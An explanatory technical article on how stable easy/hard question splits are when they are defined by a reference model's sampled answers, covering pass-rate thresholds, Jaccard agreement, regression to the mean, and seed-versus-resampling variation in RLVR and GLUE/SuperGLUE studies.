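# How stable are easy and hard splits defined by a model's own answers?

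## How a model's answers are used to divide questions into easy and hard

An easy/hard split divides the questions of a dataset into two groups by difficulty. Researchers who study language models use such splits to test easy-to-hard generalisation, in which they train a model on the easy questions and measure how well it does on the hard ones. Some datasets come with difficulty ratings from people, such as the school grade of a science question. Many have no such ratings, so researchers often use a model's answers instead. They give the model every question, score its answers, and label the ones it gets wrong as hard. The model used for sorting is called the reference model, each question is an item, and the group an item is placed in is its split membership. Language models usually sample their words at random from a distribution over likely continuations, so the same model can answer an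 item correctly once and incorrectly the next time, which can change the item's split membership.

Researchers study easy-to-hard generalization because they worry about supervision. Developers steer today's models by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which stops working once people can no longer judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to check for safety or for obedience to the user's instructions. One hope is to train models on tasks that people can still check and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures how far it carries over with the supervision gap recovered, which is the gain on hard test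 items from training on easy data divided by the gain from training on hard data.

Nobody can run that test on the tasks that prompted the worry. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when researchers cannot evaluate performance on the true task, they cannot directly measure generalisation to it. They suggest looking for stand-ins with known solutions, such as tasks that an expert can check and a layperson cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. A hard benchmark question is a stand-in of the same kind. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) score their methods against correct labels and acknowledge that real tasks beyond human ability would have none. Hase and colleagues list the same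 limitation, since they could test only on questions that people had already labelled reliably.

"Hard" in these experiments therefore has to mean hard for a particular person or model. Burns and colleagues hold that difficulty for humans is what ultimately matters, but most of their language datasets had no difficulty labels, so they made labels from the performance of models of different sizes. Hase and colleagues used mostly human measures and added a model-based one to simulate a situation where people cannot label the hard problems. In both cases the reference model stands in for the limited human supervisor. Such splits are also used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model trains on questions whose answers a program can check. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods that use a model's success rate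 to decide which questions to replay, filter out or give extra training effort.

### The rules in use

The rules differ mainly in how many answers and how many models they draw on.

- One answer, right or wrong. A model answers 1,000 questions once each and gets 400 wrong, and those 400 are the hard set. *AdaptMI* (2025), a method for teaching mathematics to small models through examples in the prompt, mentions this definition and then passes it over because it requires the correct answers; a second model scores the responses instead.
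- Pass rate against a threshold. The researcher samples several answers per item and compares the share of correct ones with a cutoff τ. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, call an item difficult if its initial success rate is below 0.1, so one correct answer in 20 makes it difficult and three in 20 do not. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) puts the cut at the other end and separates the items on which every sampled answer was correct.
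- The smallest model that succeeds. If the first, third and fourth of four models in order of size answer correctly and the second fails, Burns and colleagues give the item the difficulty of the third, from which point on every model succeeds.
- Average loss, a number that rises as a model puts less probability on the right answer. An item whose right answer gets an average probability of 0.3 from a group of models is harder than one that gets 0.8. Hase and colleagues use a measure of this type, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) grades training examples by their loss on held-out data.
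- Failure rate over many models. Six of eight reference models fail a competition problem, so its difficulty is 0.75. The example comes from Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*; *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) has the same quantity under the name "model pool failure rate".

A more elaborate version of the many-model rule comes from educational testing. The Rasch model gives every solver an ability θ and every item a difficulty β, and sets

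P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the formula to leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset, then sorted each dataset's items into ten bins of equal size. When every model has answered every item, the fitted difficulties put the items in the same order as the plain failure rate would, but the formula also places items and solvers on a common scale and can handle models that skipped some items. Because it gives each item a single β, the formula makes the strong assumption that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model. Changing the reference model tests this assumption,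 among other things.

### Success probability and pass rate

Rules that count right and wrong answers rely on each question's success probability p, which no experiment observes directly. This is the chance that a given model answers the question correctly with a fixed prompt wording and fixed decoding settings. The most important of these settings is temperature. Sampled answers are more varied when it is high and nearly always the likeliest one when it is low. The pass rate, which is the share of correct answers among N sampled ones, estimates p, but poorly when N is small.

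Chakma and colleagues distinguish the items whose true probability of a correct answer, p, is at or below the threshold τ from the items whose measured pass rate is at or below τ. A researcher observes only the second set. Suppose an item has p = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1, and the model answers the item eight times. The item belongs in the hard set, but one correct answer would give it a pass rate of 0.125, so it is classified as hard only if all eight answers are wrong. The chance of that is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the item is classified as easy 57% of the time. Items like this one, with p near the threshold, are boundary items.

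The stability of a split depends on how many questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) sampled five answers to each training example after fine-tuning and called an example unlearned if its pass rate was below 0.2, meaning that none of the five answers was correct. It found that the set of unlearned examples was stable across random seeds and sampling runs. An example with a 10% chance of a correct answer on each try would fall in that set 59% of the time and outside it 41% of the time, so a stable set suggests that few examples had a low but not negligible chance of success. That is plausible for examples the model has just trained on, since training may leave it consistently right or consistently wrong on most of them, but it is much less obvious for new questions.

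Sampling the same model again changes an item's pass rate but not p, so collecting more answers per item shrinks the effect. Other changes alter p itself, and extra sampling can't remove their effect. Retraining the reference model with a different seed, which sets the random numbers used in training, produces a slightly different model with its own p for every item. Changing the prompt or temperature also alters p, even when the model stays the same. Bao and colleagues give an example using the competition problem mentioned above. Qwen3-8B answered the original wording correctly, but on seven rewordings of the same mathematics it gave two correct answers, three wrong ones and two responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer. Ordinary sampling may account for part of this variation, since there was only one answer per wording.

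Replacing the reference model changes p for every item at once. Bao and colleagues warn that their failure rate depends on which models are in the pool, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* examines whether examples that are easy for small models stay easy for larger ones. Researchers who use several runs or models also need a rule for combining the results into one decision. Chen, He and Zhao, who call their threshold rather arbitrary, trained three times and kept only the items that fell into the same group each time, to reduce noise. Chakma and colleagues treat such a rule as a separate source of change, because it can alter which items qualify even when the runs stay the same.

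### Two ways of comparing splits

Jaccard agreement is the number of items in both of two hard sets divided by the number in at least one. If two hard sets of 100 items share 60, they contain 140 different items in total, so their Jaccard agreement is 60/140, or 0.43. This makes the overlap look smaller than saying that each set shares 60% of its items with the other. The agreement expected by chance also depends on the size of the sets. Two unrelated hard sets agree at about 0.33 if each holds half the dataset, but at about 0.05 if each holds a tenth, so a value of 0.4 is only slightly above chance for the larger sets and far above it for the smaller ones.

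Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two orderings agree. The researcher ranks all items from easiest to hardest on each measurement and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed order. Bao and colleagues, for example, found correlations of 0.354 and 0.535 between the failure rate of their eight models and human-derived difficulty on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

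Rank correlation and Jaccard agreement measure different things, and nobody can convert one into the other without knowing where in the ordering the changes fall. Suppose the hardest 100 of 1,000 items form the hard set, and on a second measurement the items in places 51 to 100 swap, in order, with those in places 101 to 150. No item has moved more than 50 places and the rank correlation is above 0.99, but half the hard set is new and Jaccard agreement is 0.33. Suppose instead that the cut divides the dataset in half, and the second measurement randomly shuffles the items within each half. Jaccard agreement is 1, but the rank correlation falls to about 0.75. A high rank correlation between two reference models therefore does not show that they would produce the same hard set.

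### Two draws from an unchanged model

The one-answer rule is simple enough to work out in full. Let "hard" mean wrong on a single draw, and sample an unchanged model twice, with the draws independent of each other. An item with success probability p lands in the hard set with probability 1 − p. It lands there both times with probability (1 − p)², and at least once with probability 1 − p², since the only way to stay out is to be right twice. Averaging over all items, which the letter E stands for, gives the agreement to expect:

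Jaccard agreement = E[(1 − p)²] / (1 − E[p²]).

This is the single-answer case of a formula that Chakma and colleagues derive for any number of answers and any threshold. It is the ratio of two expected counts, and the agreement in any one small dataset will vary around it.

The second quantity of interest is how the model does on the hard set when it answers those items afresh. An item enters the set with probability 1 − p and the model then gets it right with probability p, so

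accuracy on the hard set in a new draw = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

Both results depend on how p varies from item to item. Mean accuracy is 50% in every row of the table, and only the spread of p changes. The two middle rows use Beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) concentrates items near 0 and 1, while Beta(2, 2) concentrates them around 0.5.

| Spread of p over the items | Jaccard agreement of two hard sets | New-draw accuracy, hard set | New-draw accuracy, easy set |
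|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 25% | 75% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.43 | 40% | 60% |
| All at 0.5 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |

For Beta(0.5, 0.5), the means of p² and (1 − p)² are both 0.375 by symmetry, so Jaccard agreement is 0.375/0.625 = 0.60. For Beta(2, 2), both means are 0.30, and agreement is 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Agreement can also be calculated from the share a of hard items that the model gets right on the new draw. It equals (1 − a)/(1 + a), whatever the spread of p.

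All four models score 50%, so a researcher with one answer per item cannot tell which row applies. With two answers per item, the researcher can start to tell them apart. A hard set based on one answer per item can lose many of its items when the same model answers again. A Jaccard agreement of 0.60 between hard sets from two training seeds or two prompts is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how well one model agrees with itself.

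The rise from 0% on the draw used for selection to 25% or 40% on the next is regression to the mean. The hard set mixes items that the model rarely solves with items that it usually solves but happened to miss. Items with p above 0.5 make up 18% of the hard set under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 31% under Beta(2, 2). The model will usually solve these items on the next draw, which raises the hard set's score. For the same reason, the easy set drops from 100% to 75% or 60%, while the average over the whole dataset stays at 50%. Anyone who trained the model between the two draws and used the first as the baseline would wrongly credit the training with 25 or 40 points of improvement. Scoring the hard set again before training and using that score as the baseline removes the error.

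In a study by Chakma and colleagues, a rule removed 218 problems from a pool of hard mathematics problems because the model never received a reward for them during training. In a later evaluation with 128 answers per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. One correct answer in 128 is a low bar, and all 116 had pass rates at or below the study's threshold of 0.1, so they still counted as hard by that standard, even though the model was able to solve them.

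## Sampling the same model again: hard problems in the MATH dataset

In May 2026, Chen, He and Zhao reported in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that some hard math problems stay hard after reinforcement learning, even when the model occasionally solves them during training and receives a reward. They called these problems unlearnable. In September 2026, Chakma and colleagues repeated much of the experiment and asked whether sampling the model again would identify the same problems.

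### The claim about unlearnable problems

Both teams trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, eight in most of these experiments. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. The training step then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to that step.

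After training, Chen, He and Zhao sampled 32 answers to each problem that had started with a pass rate below 0.1. They called a problem unlearnable if, in all three training runs, the model received at least one reward for it but its pass rate was still below 0.1 at the end.

Of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% were unlearnable in all three trainings, 25.6% were learnable in all three, and 23.5% earned no reward in at least one training. The remaining 20.7% must have earned rewards every time but switched between learnable and unlearnable. They make up 27% of the problems that earned rewards in all three trainings. The same calculation gives 14% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 41% for Qwen2.5-3B, so the original results already contained some instability.

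The team first tested whether the training procedure was the cause. They fixed the number of correct answers at one in every eight and relaxed GRPO's limits on how far a training step can move the model. Neither change helped with the unlearnable problems, and neither did fine-tuning the model on correct solutions from a larger model.

Chen, He and Zhao then compared the problems' gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, and when two problems have similar gradients, training on one tends to improve the other. The unlearnable problems had gradients that differed from those of the other problems and from one another. Another language model also often graded the reasoning behind correct answers to these problems as poor. They concluded that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can hardly fix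 this. They also acknowledged that any rule of this kind will leave some problems near the boundary.

Chakma and colleagues tested how much those boundary problems matter. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B again, with the same threshold of 0.1 and 1,023 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style mathematics problems. They trained the model five times with different seeds and usually sampled 128 answers per problem to measure pass rates. They ran the experiment on a single graphics card, and 17 of the 47 settings they checked differ from the original. Most importantly, they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the original allowed 5,120. A cut-off answer usually counts as wrong, and hard problems tend to need longer answers.

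### From success probability to agreement

Suppose a fixed model answers a problem N times, each time with success probability p. The number of correct answers, K, follows a binomial distribution, K ~ Binomial(N, p). The problem enters the hard set if K is at most ⌊τN⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The chance of that is

q_N(p) = Pr(K ≤ ⌊τN⌋).

With a threshold of 0.1, eight answers allow no correct ones and 128 allow twelve.

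For two separate evaluations of the same model, the calculation is the one given earlier for single answers, with q in place of 1 − p. The problem enters the hard set both times with probability q² and at least once with probability 2q − q². The predicted Jaccard agreement is again the expected intersection of the two hard sets divided by their expected union:

J_N = E[q_N(p)²] / E[2q_N(p) − q_N(p)²].

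The table applies the first formula to four values of p. "Label changes" is the chance that two evaluations of the same problem disagree, which is 2q(1 − q).

| Success probability p | Labelled hard, N = 8 | Label changes, N = 8 | Labelled hard, N = 128 | Label changes, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 25% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 45% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 49% | 48% | 50% |
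| 0.20 | 17% | 28% | under 1% | under 1% |

With eight answers, even a problem that the model solves 2% of the time has a one in four chance of changing its label. With 128 answers, problems that it solves 2%, 5% or 20% of the time are nearly always on the correct side of the threshold. More sampling narrows the band of uncertain problems around the threshold, but a problem exactly at the threshold still changes its label half the time.

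Agreement for a whole dataset therefore depends on how many problems lie in the band. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 problems, 200 have p = 0.02, 100 have p = 0.10 and 700 have p = 0.50. At N = 8, the two hard sets should share about 163 of the 269 problems that appear in at least one of them, a Jaccard agreement of 0.61. At N = 128, they should share 223 of 273, or 0.82. Without the 100 problems at the threshold, agreement at N = 128 would be almost perfect.

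Applying the formula to real problems requires an estimate of how p is distributed. Using the measured pass rates as that estimate would make the hard set look too stable. A problem with p = 0.10 might get 7 or 18 correct answers out of 128, and either result would place it further from the threshold than it really is. Chakma and colleagues instead used Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method, which finds the distribution of p that makes the observed counts most likely, without assuming a particular shape.

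### How many answers a stable hard set needs

For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the 1,023 problems, the predicted agreement between two evaluations is 0.63 with 8 answers per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. If the two hard sets are the same size, an agreement of 0.63 means that the second set replaces about 23% of the problems in the first, and an agreement of 0.88 means that it replaces about 7%. GRPO also samples 8 answers per problem in these experiments, so a researcher who estimates difficulty from a single training step should expect agreement at the low end of this range.

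Higher agreement requires many more answers. An agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 answers per problem, 0.90 takes 242, and 0.95 takes 2,111, which for this dataset means more than two million answers per evaluation. The estimates for 0.90 and 0.95 are less certain because they extrapolate beyond the 128 answers per problem used to fit the distribution. At such large N, the prediction depends on exactly how many problems have pass rates very close to 0.1. 128 answers per problem are too few to determine this, because the standard error of a pass rate near 0.1 is still 0.027, which makes a problem with p = 0.09 hard to distinguish from one with p = 0.11.

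Adding answers can slightly lower agreement. The formula predicts 0.742 for 10 answers per problem and 0.723 for 19. Both budgets allow one correct answer, since 1.0 and 1.9 both round down to 1, so the actual cutoff is 0.10 with 10 answers and 0.053 with 19. The extra answers make each pass rate more precise, but they also make the rule stricter, which shrinks the hard set and moves its boundary to different problems. At 20 answers the rule allows two correct ones, and the cutoff returns to 0.10. Because of these jumps, Chakma and colleagues report the budget from which agreement stays above a target, ignoring any earlier, temporary rise above it. Anyone using a threshold of 0.1 can avoid the problem by sampling a multiple of ten answers.

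The formula fits the evaluations the team had already run. It gives an agreement of 0.800 at N = 32, where they measured 0.798, and 0.876 at N = 128, where they measured 0.877. These checks are weak because the distribution of p came from the same 128-answer data. For a stronger test, the team chose two budgets they had not yet tried and recorded a prediction and an interval for each before generating any new answers. They then generated 212,784 answers, enough for two evaluations at each budget.

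| Answers per problem | Predicted agreement (95% interval) | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.813 (0.770 to 0.853) | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.840 (0.798 to 0.879) | 0.874 |

Both measurements fall inside their intervals, but each is about 0.03 above the prediction. The team did not correct this gap. It may arise because both evaluations use the same answer-checking program, which would repeat its mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak because the earlier checks had errors in both directions. Someone following the formula would sample slightly more than necessary, which is the safer error.

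The team also tried a simpler model in which every problem has the same p, chosen to give a hard set of the right size. Its predicted agreement differed from the measured agreement by 0.19 to 0.53. We can therefore tell little about a hard set's stability from its size.

The budgets apply only to this model, dataset and threshold. Chakma and colleagues made a smaller check with Llama-3.2-3B, dividing 32 answers per problem into two blocks of 16. They measured an agreement of 0.68, which matched the formula's result to two decimals, but the distribution used in the formula again came from the same answers. They also tried Qwen2.5-1.5B but didn't count the result as evidence, because the answer-checking program couldn't find a final answer in 79% of the model's responses under the length cap. The hard set therefore mostly reflected which answers the cap had cut off.

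### Eight answers in rubric scoring

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) provide a second measurement in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, using tasks that have no single correct answer, such as medical questions. A judge model checks each response against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentions a necessary warning. Each criterion has a pass rate, as a mathematics problem does. The team split 48 responses per task into six blocks of eight and compared each criterion's pass rate across the blocks.

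Over all criteria, the correlation between two blocks of eight responses was between 0.94 and 0.96 on the four datasets. Many criteria are met by almost every response or missed by almost every response, and these keep the correlation high even if eight responses are too few to measure the others reliably. Among the uncertain criteria, those with pass rates between 10% and 90% over all 48 responses, Yazdani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 to 0.72. For 26% to 32% of these criteria, one block had a majority of passes and the other did not.

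Sampling alone would produce a correlation of about this size. If the true success probabilities of the uncertain criteria were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, two blocks of eight independent responses would correlate at 0.68. Inconsistent judging probably plays a small part, because when the team asked the judge for three verdicts on the same response and criterion, an individual verdict differed from the majority only about 1.3% of the time. This experiment used a cutoff of half and the mathematics experiment used a tenth, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, this experiment confirms on other data that results can change frequently near a cutoff even when the overall correlation is high.

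### Resampling compared with retraining

Chakma and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and found an agreement of 0.798 between two evaluations of the same checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at one point in training). Agreement was 0.751 between checkpoints trained from different seeds. If the hard sets are the same size, resampling replaces about 11% of their problems, and changing the seed replaces about 14%.

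The team expresses this as a share of the disagreement. Resampling gives a disagreement of 1 − 0.798 = 0.202, and a new seed gives 1 − 0.751 = 0.249, so resampling alone produces 81% as much disagreement as a new seed. A researcher who compared hard sets from two training runs and attributed every difference to training would therefore overstate the effect of training. The comparison between seeds already includes sampling noise, because each checkpoint produces its own answers.

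The 81% share should fall as N grows, because the disagreement from sampling shrinks while a real difference between two trained models remains. At N = 128 the disagreement was 0.123 from sampling alone and 0.166 between seeds, which gives 74%. The drop fits this expectation but may be partly chance, because the figure for seeds at N = 128 comes from one pair of training runs, while the figure at N = 32 averages ten pairs. The experiment is also weak evidence about other kinds of retraining. All five runs applied a fairly short course of reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model, which probably left them more alike than models trained separately from the start.

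Raising the length cap had no visible effect on the hard set beyond ordinary resampling. The team evaluated all 1,023 problems again with 128 answers of up to 5,120 tokens each, and the share of cut-off answers fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. The resulting hard set agreed with the one from the shorter cap at 0.898, compared with 0.877 for two evaluations under the same cap. The models had still been trained under the shorter cap, so this check can't show what training with longer answers would have done.

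### How combining runs changes the hard set

Chen, He and Zhao's rule keeps only the problems that get the same label in every training run. Chakma and colleagues applied it to five runs instead of three. To isolate the rule's effect, they started from the 292 problems on which one checkpoint had a pass rate of 0.1 or less over 128 answers, then varied only how the rule treats problems that never earned a reward.

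| Which of the 292 problems the rule leaves out | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Those without a reward in at least one of the five trainings | 74 |
| Those without a reward in one particular training | 145 to 150 |
| Those without a correct answer in 128 later answers | 181 |
| Those without a reward in all five trainings | 228 |

The first row is the published rule. Which of the five trainings a researcher happened to use would change the size of the set by at most 5 problems, while the choice between the first and last rows changes it by 154. (The main text of the paper describes the 181 as problems with no correct answers. Its appendix describes them as problems solved at least once, and only that description fits the paper's other counts.)

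The model earned a reward on each of the 154 problems in some training runs but not in others. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time and tries it 100 times in each run. The chance that it earns no reward on that problem in a given run is 37%. Over five runs, the chance that this happens at least once is 90%, and the chance that it happens every time is below 1%. The published rule would therefore very likely drop the problem and the alternative would almost certainly keep it, although both rules are meant to remove problems for which the model had no correct answer to learn from.

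Requiring a hard label in every run has a similar effect at the other end of the set. With 32 answers per run, a problem at p = 0.02 gets a hard label in 99.6% of single runs and in all five runs 98% of the time. A problem at p = 0.08 also belongs in the hard set, but it gets a hard label in 75% of single runs and in all five only 24% of the time. Each added run removes more of the problems just below the threshold, until only those with p = 0 remain. The model never earns a reward on those, so the rule about rewards removes them too, and enough runs would leave no problems at all.

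Five runs don't reach that point, but the bias is already large. Of the problems that survived all five runs, 97.6% were in the hard set from 128 answers, but they included only 54% of that set. This may be acceptable for Chen, He and Zhao, who wanted clear examples to analyse, because the strict rule selects problems that are almost all truly hard. But the survivors are harder than the typical hard problem, so findings about them may not apply to the rest. The share of problems that counts as unlearnable also depends on how many times the researchers trained.

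When the model stays the same, pooling the answers works better than combining labels. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of using 128 answers to decide whether a problem is hard. The first pools all the answers and allows up to 12 correct. The second splits them into four blocks of 32, labels a block hard if it has at most 3 correct answers, and calls the problem hard only if all four blocks are labeled hard. The cutoff is the same proportion in both, since 12/128 equals 3/32. A problem with 2, 5, 1 and 3 correct answers in the four blocks is hard under the first rule, because the total is 11, but not under the second, because one block has 5.

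Two repetitions of the pooled rule agreed at 0.877, and two repetitions of the four-block rule agreed at 0.791, a difference of 0.086 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.135). The four-block rule reproduces less well because a few lucky answers in any one block can remove a problem, while pooling lets good and bad blocks cancel out. This result covers one fixed model. Separate training runs can differ in p, and pooling their answers would estimate an average over the runs, which may not be what a researcher wants to know.

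### What survives of the unlearnable problems

An unstable hard set could still support a correct conclusion about hard problems in general. Chakma and colleagues tested this by training on the easy, learnable and unlearnable groups that Chen, He and Zhao had published. For every 100 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.380 in the easy group, 0.112 in the learnable group and 0.042 in the unlearnable group. The 95% interval for the unlearnable group is 0.026 to 0.059, which excludes zero, so reward on these problems does rise, at a little over a third of the rate for the learnable group.

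So the name "unlearnable" is too strong, but the difference between the groups is real. The original team had chosen the groups from other training runs, and the difference also appeared in new ones, so it is hard to dismiss as regression to the mean. It was clear even though each group contained some misplaced problems, which would be expected to blur it.

The gradient evidence held up less well. A problem's gradient is an average over its correct answers, and hard problems have few. Out of 200 answers per problem, the unlearnable group had a median of 8 correct and the easy group had 65. An average over 8 answers is noisier than an average over 65, and noise makes two gradients look less alike. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in a single answer's gradient has ten times the squared length of the signal. The measured similarity would then be about 44% of the true similarity for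 averages over 8 answers and about 87% for averages over 65. The easy problems would seem about twice as similar to each other as the unlearnable ones even if the true similarities were equal.

In the team's unadjusted comparison, gradients were 2.33 times as similar within the easy group as within the unlearnable group. When they used exactly 11 correct answers for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% interval of 1.26 to 1.88. A gap also remained at the three smaller numbers of answers they tried. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had 11 correct answers, and those are the easier ones, so the adjusted ratio for the whole group could be higher. Unequal sampling therefore accounts for part of the original gap, but exactly how much is unknown.

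Uncertainty about which problems belong in the hard set also makes the ratio less certain. The team simulated many hard sets that could have come from the same model and recalculated the ratio for each. Changes in membership alone gave the ratio a 95% range 0.41 wide with eight answers per problem, 0.31 with 16, and 0.14 with 128. The team's original interval for the ratio, which left out this source of error, was about 0.50 wide. With eight answers, treating the hard set as fixed would therefore ignore an uncertainty nearly as large as the one reported.

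It is still unclear why unlearnable problems improve slowly. They contribute to fewer training steps than learnable problems, an average of 2.1 per run against 3.1, because the model more often gets all eight answers wrong. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems in this analysis contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. GRPO also scales each update by how much the rewards vary within a group, but that scaling was about 17% larger for unlearnable problems than for easy ones, so it can't explain the slow improvement. The model may also learn little from its correct answers to these problems, perhaps because it reached them through bad reasoning. That would fit the poor reasoning that Chen, He and Zhao reported, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't check because they hadn't stored the answers from training.

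The researchers also tested whether the rule used to define difficult problems affects the trained model. They compared two closely related rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. They trained five models under each rule, along with comparison models for which they removed the same number of problems at random. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably, so it doesn't show that the two rules are equally good. It does make a large effect unlikely for this model and dataset, even though the rules select very different sets of problems.

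## Retraining the reference model with another seed: GLUE, SuperGLUE and CIFAR-10

Chakma and colleagues found agreement of 0.751 between training seeds, against 0.798 for resampling, but the figure for seeds reflects both training and sampling. Experiments with classifiers separate the two. A classifier with fixed weights always gives an item the same label, so if two classifiers trained from different seeds disagree on an item, the difference must come from training.

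### What a training seed changes

Researchers usually make a classifier from a pretrained language model by adding a new final layer and fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. The seed sets the new layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples, as *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) explains for models that combine text and images. It usually also controls dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which initial weights and data order contributed equally to the variation in performance. When researchers also repeat the pretraining, the seed sets every initial weight in the network.

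The training examples do not fully determine how a model should treat new items, so two runs can fit them equally well and still classify an ambiguous item differently. Small differences in the weights are enough to change the answer. These changes have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 5,000 items, of which 500 are uncertain, and each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each uncertain item right. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs is then only about 0.2 percentage points, because the gains and losses mostly cancel, even though any two runs will disagree on about 250 items.

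Two runs with equal accuracy can fail on different items. Suppose two models each score 80% on 1,000 items, so each gets 200 wrong. Their hard sets have a Jaccard agreement of 1 if they miss the same 200 items and 0 if they have no misses in common. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about 40 of the 360 items that at least one of them missed, for an agreement of about 0.11.

### Five fine-tuning runs on GLUE and SuperGLUE

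In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They trained five models per task, each with a different seed, and compared all ten pairs. They measured consistency, the share of items on which two models give the same prediction, and correct-consistency, the share on which both are right.

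Consistency on the classification tasks ranged from 98.1% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, to 67.6% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. These figures cover all items, easy and hard. To find the stability of the hard set, let e be the average error rate and d the share of items on which two models disagree. On a task with two possible answers, exactly one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree. The share of items that both get wrong is therefore e − d/2, the share that at least one gets wrong is e + d/2, and

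Jaccard agreement = (e − d/2) / (e + d/2).

On QQP, for example, the error rate is 7.98% and the models disagree on 4.00% of items, which gives 5.98/9.98, or 0.60. The table shows the formula's results for seven two-answer tasks whose published accuracy, consistency and correct-consistency are compatible with one another.

| Task | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Predictions that differ | Jaccard agreement of hard sets |
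|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 85.1% (0.24) | 5.2% | 0.70 |
| RTE, GLUE version: does one text imply another? | 84.0% (0.47) | 7.2% | 0.63 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% (0.07) | 4.0% | 0.60 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% (0.16) | 3.2% | 0.55 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% (2.83) | 20.9% | 0.50 |
| MultiRC: is a proposed answer about a passage right? | 79.0% (12.21) | 23.8% | 0.28 |
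| COPA: which cause or effect is likelier? | 73.2% (12.83) | 32.4% | 0.25 |

QQP has the steadiest accuracy in the study, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, but a new seed still replaces a quarter of its hard set. High consistency over all items does not guarantee a stable hard set either. Models agree more often on QNLI than on BoolQ, but the hard set for QNLI is less stable because its disagreement rate of 3.2% is large compared with its error rate of 5.5%. For every dataset in the table, hard sets from different seeds still overlap more than they would if the errors were unrelated. Unrelated errors would give an agreement of about 0.03 for QNLI.

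Regression to the mean appears here too. A second run gets about 17% of the first run's hard items right on BoolQ, 25% on QQP and 29% on QNLI. A researcher who tests another training method on those items therefore needs a second ordinary run as the baseline.

The low agreement on MultiRC and COPA probably has a different cause. The standard deviation was above 12 points across five runs, which suggests that some runs failed to learn the task. The same seems to have happened with the SuperGLUE version of RTE, a task that appears in both collections. Accuracy varied by 18.22 points on that version and by 0.47 on the GLUE version, although the two had almost the same number of training examples (2,500 and 2,490). Zhou and colleagues used twice the learning rate for the SuperGLUE version, which may have made training fail for some seeds. Anyone choosing a reference model would notice a failed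 run from its accuracy and discard it, so the first four rows of the table are a better guide to ordinary seed changes.

Two of the published figures for how often both models are correct cannot be right. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the mean accuracy is 90.3%. Two models with that mean accuracy can miss at most 19.3% of items between them, so both must be right on at least 80.7%, but the paper reports 52.3%. The figure for CB, a small three-answer task, has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues use the MRPC figure to argue that consistent predictions are not always accurate, but an impossible figure cannot support that argument. The reported accuracy and consistency for MRPC are plausible, and they imply a Jaccard agreement of about 0.43 between the two models' errors.

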